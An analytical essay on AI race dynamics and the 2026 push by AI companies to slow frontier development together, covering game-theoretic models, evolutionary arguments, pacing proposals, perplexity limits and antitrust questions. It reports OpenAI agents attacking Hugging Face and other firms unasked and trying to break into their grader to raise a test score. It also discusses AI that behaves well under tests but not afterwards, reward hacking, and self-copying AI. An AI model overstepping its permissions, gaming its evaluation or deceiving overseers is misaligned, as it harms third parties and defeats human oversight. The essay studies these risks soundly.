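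AI also has large benefits that don't depend on who is ahead. A better model can help a scientist or a programmer even if every rival's model improves by the same amount, which makes AI more like the hawk's eyesight than the elk's antlers. But this is mainly a reason to build AI, not to build it as fast as possible. A slower pace would hurt people who need these benefits soon, but it would delay the benefits rather than eliminate them.

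Katzke and Futerman describe how a government could rationally race despite a great danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, which would threaten human survival. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one. They consider any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, because China would either lose control of it or use it to dominate them. They will then race, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent one.

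The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that defeat is as bad as extinction. If Chinese domination were half as bad as extinction, and China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, the expected harm from holding back would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), which is as bad as an 11 percent chance of extinction. The two choices would then be nearly equal, and an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 15 percent would make holding back better. The example also assumes that an American project would stop China from building its own, but it might make China hurry.

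### When the winner loses too

Katja Grace thinks the comparison with an arms race is wrong. In a 2023 article for Time, she argues that one side in a classic arms race could get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too.

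However, a shared danger is not enough to stop a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, yet the teams still race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this can happen. If a catastrophe would hurt every side equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out of every side's calculation, and they decide based on their fear of coming second.

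The added risk of sprinting cancels out only if the overall danger is the same whatever one side does. Suppose your sprint has a 10 percent chance of breaking the ice and Bob's has a 20 percent chance. If you walk and Bob has a 30 percent chance of sprinting, the overall risk is 6 percent. If you sprint and he doesn't as a result, it is 10 percent. If you both sprint, it is 28 percent. At these odds, even if your sprint is sure to stop Bob's, it makes the crossing safer only if he was more likely than not to sprint. Grace likewise says that the right choice depends on how others respond and how much safer a slower pace would be.

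What the winner would get also depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance that the effects of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Many of the others thought the danger was smaller.

Grace adds that the payoffs for developers can differ from those for everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters to the companies' investors and researchers. Her argument is therefore more convincing as advice to the public than as a prediction of what companies will do.

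Katzke and Futerman make a related argument about governments. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they accept the main assumptions of those who want to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They then argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

- **War.** A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. It might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but the race would then be too close for either side to spend much time on safety.
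- **Loss of control.** The leader's AI would have to improve so fast that nobody could catch up, probably through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable successors. Developers would then have the least time to learn how to control it. If they failed, they would have lost control of something stronger than any army.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such an AI could use it against their own country's institutions as well as against foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that it was meant to protect.

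Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments that take these dangers seriously are in a trust dilemma.

Their argument about the size of the advantage is good. A country a few months behind can keep up if AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, so there is little reason to sprint. A sprint is very dangerous if one country could suddenly leave the others behind. But they say less about the cases in between. An AI that gave its owner a clear military edge for several years, without threatening anyone's nuclear weapons, might be worth racing for and would be less likely to provoke a war.

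The trust dilemma also depends on what leaders believe. A president who is confident that American engineers can control a superintelligence, and that China won't risk an attack, may prefer winning alone to joint restraint, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma for that president. Other leaders may see the danger and accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Katzke and Futerman therefore make a strong case that governments should not race, but a weaker case that well-informed governments won't race.

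The argument applies less to companies. A company cannot hope to dominate the world's armies on its own while governments can still stop it, and it would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Its leaders may sincerely fear superintelligence but still expect a less careful rival to build it if they stop.

### Does competition breed a rival?

In biological terms, the race among AI companies is symmetric and within a species, like the race among elk. The comparison fits because much of what a company gains from a better model is rank, which it loses when a rival releases a better one.

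Unlike elk, which can't take over each other's antlers, AI developers can copy one another. A company can hire a rival's researchers, read its papers or distil its models. One company's advances therefore help its rivals too, which makes a lead harder to keep.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that the competition could also produce something new. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, summarise his argument before criticising it. Natural selection doesn't need DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin showed that it needs only three conditions, and Hendrycks thinks AI meets them all:

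- **Variation.** There are many AI systems, and they differ.
- **Differences in success.** Some systems are more likely than others to survive and be the basis of new ones.
- **Inheritance.** New systems keep some features of the old ones.

Natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would protect people from AI systems far more capable than themselves. He therefore expects competition to favour systems that preserve themselves and gain power, whatever their developers intended. AI systems can also change much faster than living things. If he is right, a race among people would create a rival to people, a risk that elk do not face when they compete by growing antlers.

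Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who does the selecting. Dogs meet all three, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people decided which dogs could have puppies and often killed those that attacked them. AI systems are so far in a similar position. To get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, engineers made large, deliberate changes, with some idea of what they would do, and borrowed ideas from other systems. GPT-4 did not copy itself with small random changes and compete in the wild. Engineers can also look for signs of deceit and discard the systems that show them.

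AI companies can also bargain with each other, whereas trees cannot agree to stay short. The companies could agree not to build systems with certain dangerous traits, much as breeders kept wheat short.

These are good objections to the idea that selection must make AI selfish, but they don't show that developers will select for the right things. Some breeders want fierce dogs, and an army may want a ruthless AI. Many developers are also competing, and one that insists on obedience may lose customers to another whose systems get more done with less supervision. Even careful selection has side effects. In the flour beetles, selection for large mandibles in males left females with less room for eggs.

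Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. An AI that understood how its developers tested it might behave well during the tests and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to deceive people like this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to an argument about gradual evolution. But training might produce a deceptive system by accident, without many generations of selection, which Boudry and Friederich accept their argument does not rule out.

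Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make AI systems very dangerous in one situation, where the systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. The systems would then be like domestic animals that had gone feral. Developers would therefore have to keep control over which systems get copied, which becomes harder if they let AI systems design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich expect that such systems would plan their changes rather than evolve blindly, but the AI would be making those plans instead of the developers.

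## The AI companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of rival American AI companies began to argue that frontier AI was improving too fast and that they should slow down together. They called this pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable models improve without halting their development. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some of their work, but the companies had not agreed on a common limit.

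### A request from inside the companies

In June OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow the development of frontier AI when necessary. Anthropic had made a similar appeal a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the statement's release, and by September there were 1,386. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

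The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. They did not ask their employers to slow down. They believed that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to slow them all down at once.

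Some signers added personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort had to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

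That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skills, and nobody had asked them to attack these companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast soon afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". He wanted to give society time to protect itself against what the new models could do.

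### Amodei's three steps

OpenAI released a new model, Astra, at the start of September. A few days later, Pachocki argued in an essay that companies had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

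*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the most detailed plan. Amodei had changed his mind about the speed of AI development for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had caused little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

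His plan had three steps, which the companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

- Each company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like that of employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can improve without checks. Some of this would need government support, because it might otherwise be illegal.
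- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one.

The first step has a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to it at once, whatever its rivals did. The first step would also make the second easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI companies, restraint is harder to maintain when a company can hide its progress, and a company would find it difficult to hide a sudden speedup from evaluators who work on site. But the evaluators can reassure other companies only if they are free to share their findings with those companies or the public.

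In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had already called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks this made little sense, because nobody could have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying them to learn how to align later models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

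This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but a pause could also have given people time for other work. The signers of the July statement complained that the world still had no technical or political means of slowing AI down. Governments and companies could have worked on those means in 2023, however simple the models were.

### Racing to the top

Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable. He wants Anthropic to stay near the front and set an example that its rivals have to follow, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) explains one way this works. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

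If he is right, this is a rare arms race in which escalation helps people outside it, because good safety practices remain useful when every company has them.

Mowshowitz doubts that it is worthwhile overall. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety encourages its rivals to compete on both superintelligence and safety. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices just to get hired, which could mislead other companies about how much those practices matter. Amodei accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that being ahead makes a company's example more influential but also speeds up the field.

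### What the others said

Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had taken a similar position in his comment on the July statement. He wrote that the world could capture AI's benefits and manage the risks "only if we build the tools to pace the frontier" before it needed them. He was referring to the riskiest capabilities, not AI in general. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

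None of these remarks committed a company to slowing down. People can agree that it would be useful to have a way to slow down without agreeing on when to use it.

The US government offered an agreement about safety rather than the speed of AI development. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and at the same meeting he backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

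*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, because the accord encouraged other companies to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Both descriptions seem fair. The accord could make it easier to see what a company is doing, which a slowdown would require, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

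### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

If the leading steelmakers agreed to produce less steel, prices would rise and a court would easily recognise a cartel. An agreement among AI companies to release better models less often could look much the same, because their customers would keep paying for older models.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means companies cannot defend them by arguing that they do more good than harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harm to it.

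Passing the cutback test would not help the companies in court. If they all slow down equally, their ranking stays the same and each saves money, which is what the members of a cartel hope for. The case for pacing is that it would make everyone else safer, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that companies and professions cannot justify an agreement to restrict competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

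AI companies can reasonably answer that shared safety research and common tests are different from a limit on output. A Lawfare article proposes that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission confirm in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. It also suggests safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Another Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable thing the industry could do for safety, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

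Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case in the United States can collect three times their losses. The companies faced an antitrust class action in September. They asked for an exemption, but the Trump administration replied that they were "moat-digging", meaning that they were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

This suspicion has some basis. A rich company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new one can, and a rule that made every company improve at half its usual speed would keep followers behind for longer. But if the rule instead set a fixed limit on how capable models can be, the leaders would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. Whether pacing would protect the leading companies therefore depends a lot on whether it limits how capable AI can be or how fast it improves.

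The companies also have two legal ways to slow down without an exemption. Each can slow down on its own, since the law concerns agreements. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, because American courts have long allowed competitors to ask jointly for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. The businesses along the road out of Ithaca could get a limit on the size of their signs this way. In his November essay Amodei asked for such a law. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, and he wanted companies that obeyed the law to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

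### Pauses and delays

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work during the second half of the year.

| When | Company | What it did | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Put off pretraining its next model | At least six weeks |
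| From 30 November | Anthropic | Began a waiting period before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It began the September pause after a research model got limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Since that pause ended, it has trained its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it paused both times because of its own problems, not as part of an industry-wide slowdown.

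Anthropic's delay is closer to deliberate pacing. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the new model's alignment, and was not reacting to an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

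Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage, but it is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

Anthropic also appears to have kept its September promise about evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. That was quick, but it is too early to know whether the evaluators will see enough to catch a company that is trying to hide something.

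The 14-day waiting period is a smaller sacrifice. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 120 days, its researchers would have to use the previous model 12 percent of the time. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That would raise the share to between 50 and 75 percent. If AI now contributes as much to Anthropic's research as Amodei believes, the company could hardly adopt the longer wait alone without falling behind.

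### Has anyone slowed down?

No available measure shows that frontier AI as a whole has slowed. OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was on sale by 18 November, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

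But a modest slowdown would be hard to detect. The research organisation METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, delaying every frontier model by six weeks would reduce the length of task the best AI could complete at a given time by about 21 percent, and an 11-day delay would reduce it by about 6 percent. New models arrive irregularly and vary in quality, so nobody could confidently detect changes of this size.

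A delay at one company also delays the frontier by less than it delays the company. Suppose Anthropic is due to finish a model on 1 March, and OpenAI is due to finish an equally capable one on 22 March. If Anthropic delays by six weeks, it finishes on 12 April, but the world still gets a model this capable on 22 March, only three weeks later than it would have. If OpenAI were also due to finish on 1 March, Anthropic's delay would not delay the frontier.

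Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the companies that set it. The criticism is fair as far as OpenAI's own models go, but restraint by one company has a limited effect, and Altman could not slow the frontier much without Anthropic and Google.

Some critics think even a successful version of Amodei's plan would be too slow to start and too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction, but believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is too short for that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

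### Limiting perplexity

Before companies can agree to limit AI capability, they need a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had kept its scores private, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors see how capable its models were.

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. Suppose that a passage has three tokens, and that the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To find the perplexity, multiply the inverses of these probabilities and take the cube root, because there are three of them:

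perplexity = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, which is a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code. The table lists the published losses and converts them into easier terms, assuming natural logarithms. The last column is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token.

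| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A later model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% |

These seemingly small differences accumulate over a long passage. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text about ten billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 does. To predict code that well, a model has to learn a lot about what the code is for.

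Prediction is also equivalent to compression, because a computer can store predictable text in less space. Storing 1,000 tokens would take about 1,430 bits at a loss of 0.99 and about 1,100 bits at 0.76. Pachocki thinks that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training better compressors, and that developers' other techniques mainly put it to use.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the more obvious limit on computing power because perplexity reflects gains from better training methods and data. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips. If their methods became twice as efficient, a company could stay within a fixed computing limit and still build a model that used to require twice as much computing power.

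On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to keep competing, which they credited with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but to agree on how far AI could exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't.

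The scores give little sign that OpenAI has slowed. Its models' losses fell steeply in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. But developers need months to train and release a model, so much of this improvement probably reflects decisions made before the September essays. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

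It is also hard to know where to set a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The developers learned that the model at 0.76 was good at mathematics only after building it. A company that waits at 0.72 can't rule out that the dangerous abilities begin at 0.74.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the losses of his company's models and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he described loss as an excellent research tool. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would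 push them towards more reinforcement learning.

His example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of general capability and o1 scores 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The whole difference arose after pretraining, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason through a problem before answering. This training doesn't change o1's perplexity.

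OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that the company's pretraining scores hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although its models became far more useful. If the companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have released most of what it built in those years.

Comparing companies is even harder, partly because the score depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so each has a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss per token is 1.00. If the other divides it into 125 shorter tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.80, which looks like a large lead. The companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but their scores still wouldn't be comparable, because each company tests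 its models on its own private code and some code is easier to predict.

A company could exploit this by choosing harder code for the test, which would raise its measured loss and make it appear safely short of the limit. A shared test would be more reliable, but it would have to stay secret, because a developer who had seen it could train a model to do badly on it. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could at least see how each company had calculated its score.

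Kaplan's last and most troubling objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for a high score may learn to get the score without doing the task properly. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents even tried to break into the system that graded them. Similarly, when the Washington naval treaty limited battleships, navies built more cruisers. But cruisers were a good deal less powerful than battleships, whereas a model with limited pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning might not be less dangerous than the model it replaced.

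These objections count against using perplexity alone, and Pachocki had already suggested combining it with other measures. The companies could add limits on reinforcement learning or test scores, but each limit would need its own definition and checks. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is still useful for tracking one company's progress over time, even if it can't be used to rank rivals. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not proposed a concrete alternative.

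Publishing the scores could also lead the companies to take more risks. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks when the race is close. If the companies never agree on a limit, scores meant to help them slow down could instead show each company how little ground it needs to gain to win.

Amodei's waiting period avoids some of these difficulties because it sets a length of time instead of a limit on intelligence. An evaluator would need to know when a company finished training a model and what its researchers had used the model for since. But someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and the company could try to avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

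## Would a coordinated slowdown be a good thing?

Bull elk could all grow smaller antlers without leaving any elk worse off, but if every AI developer slowed down, people would have to wait longer for the benefits of better models. Even if companies and governments agreed on a slowdown and everyone kept to it, it would be worthwhile only if the extra time reduced the danger enough to outweigh the delay in those benefits.

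### The case for taking longer

For years, even people who feared that AI might kill everyone seldom proposed slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accused them of a double standard, because they were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade a lot of people not to build a bad one. She pointed out that AI could be slowed without sabotage or a world government. Funders could move money to safer research, governments could limit the supply of chips, and laboratories could agree on precautions in advance, as biologists did at Asilomar. She thought that slowing AI was probably a good idea, but her main point was that it deserved more thought.

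Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, set out the argument in more detail in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that people could permanently lose control of AI if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure they can control the next generation. Some opponents of a slowdown accept that this could happen, and Carlsmith says their plan for that case amounts to dying.

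He wants developers to have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than take a single long pause and then return to racing. Whoever set the standard would keep weighing the benefits of more time against the costs. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would take at least a few extra years to reach superintelligence, but he is much less sure which kinds of slowdown would do more good than harm in the actual world.

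### What the time would be for

The main use of a slowdown would be alignment research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to do all of it, so he wants AI systems to do much of the work. A slowdown would then have to leave researchers plenty of computing power and fairly capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's scientists can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects such enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human biology.

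Companies could also use the time to improve their security, as OpenAI did during its September pause. Governments and the public would have longer to decide what they want. Grace notes that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so people need to use only a tiny part of them well. Public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 as Covid spread.

There is some evidence that alignment research makes progress. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model on people's ratings of its answers, and people then preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times as large. But this training also made AI a much better product, which probably sped up the race. The result is also not evidence that the same method would control a superintelligence, because a model can learn to give answers that people rate highly without sharing their aims.

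The history of gene splicing is somewhat encouraging, since biologists needed only about three years to find good evidence that the danger was small. However, they did most of that work after the pause had ended, and they could test the bacteria on mice. There is no comparable way to test whether humanity would survive a superintelligence. No study has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so every estimate of the value of a slowdown depends on a guess about the size of that effect.

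The timing of a slowdown also matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that could be dangerous, because they could then study it instead of guessing what it would be like. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore recommends moving quickly at first and pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

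If Bostrom is right, a month's pause would be worth more later than it is now. But his plan requires developers to stop when their new system is most valuable and most tempting to use. The plan is also risky if AI systems are designing their own successors by then, because AI could become much more capable while developers hesitate for a few weeks.

### How many lives would a delay cost?

Bostrom makes the most serious argument against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a safe superintelligence might make it possible to prevent most of those deaths. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without treatment and is considering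 an operation that might also be fatal.

He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by lowering everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old today. Building it then increases the average remaining lifespan if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

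These numbers are striking, but most people who want a slowdown aren't proposing to give up superintelligence for ever. They need to know what each year of delay costs. About 62 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose that superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths. Since extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, a year's delay breaks even for people now alive if it cuts the risk of extinction by

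62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

For example, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, but not if it lowered the risk only to 9.5 percent. The table gives the break-even point under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.76 |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 |
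| AI would prevent every death, but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone | 0.6 |
| Only the survival of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country counts | about 0.07 |
| Only the survival of an 80-year-old counts | about 5 |
| Only humanity's long-term survival counts | about 0.1 |

In the third row, a fifth of those who died while waiting would have been killed by the AI anyway, so the delay causes fewer deaths. The next two rows show why the old and the young could reasonably disagree. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year and may not live to see a delayed cure, while a 20-year-old has time to wait. But many old people also care about their grandchildren, and many young people care about their parents.

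It makes no difference if the cures take years to reach people. A year's delay would still put everything back by a year.

A slowdown might not delay all the benefits, however. Grace suggests that narrower AI systems could do a lot for medicine without the dangers of superintelligence. If they made people healthier in the meantime, the delay would do less harm. Bostrom agrees that good treatments for ageing would justify a much longer delay, but he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials.

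Current proposals would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei wants to make law would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A four-month delay would lead to at most 21 million deaths, which a 0.25-percentage-point cut in risk would offset. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

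### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculates the best length of delay. Let *P* be the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it now, and let *r* be the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. People die at a rate of *m*₀ a year before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. Waiting a little longer increases life expectancy as long as

*rP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

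The left side is the fall in risk from waiting. The first term on the right is the loss of people who die during the wait and whom a successful launch would have saved. The last term is a small correction for the life that people enjoy while they wait. Rearranging, developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

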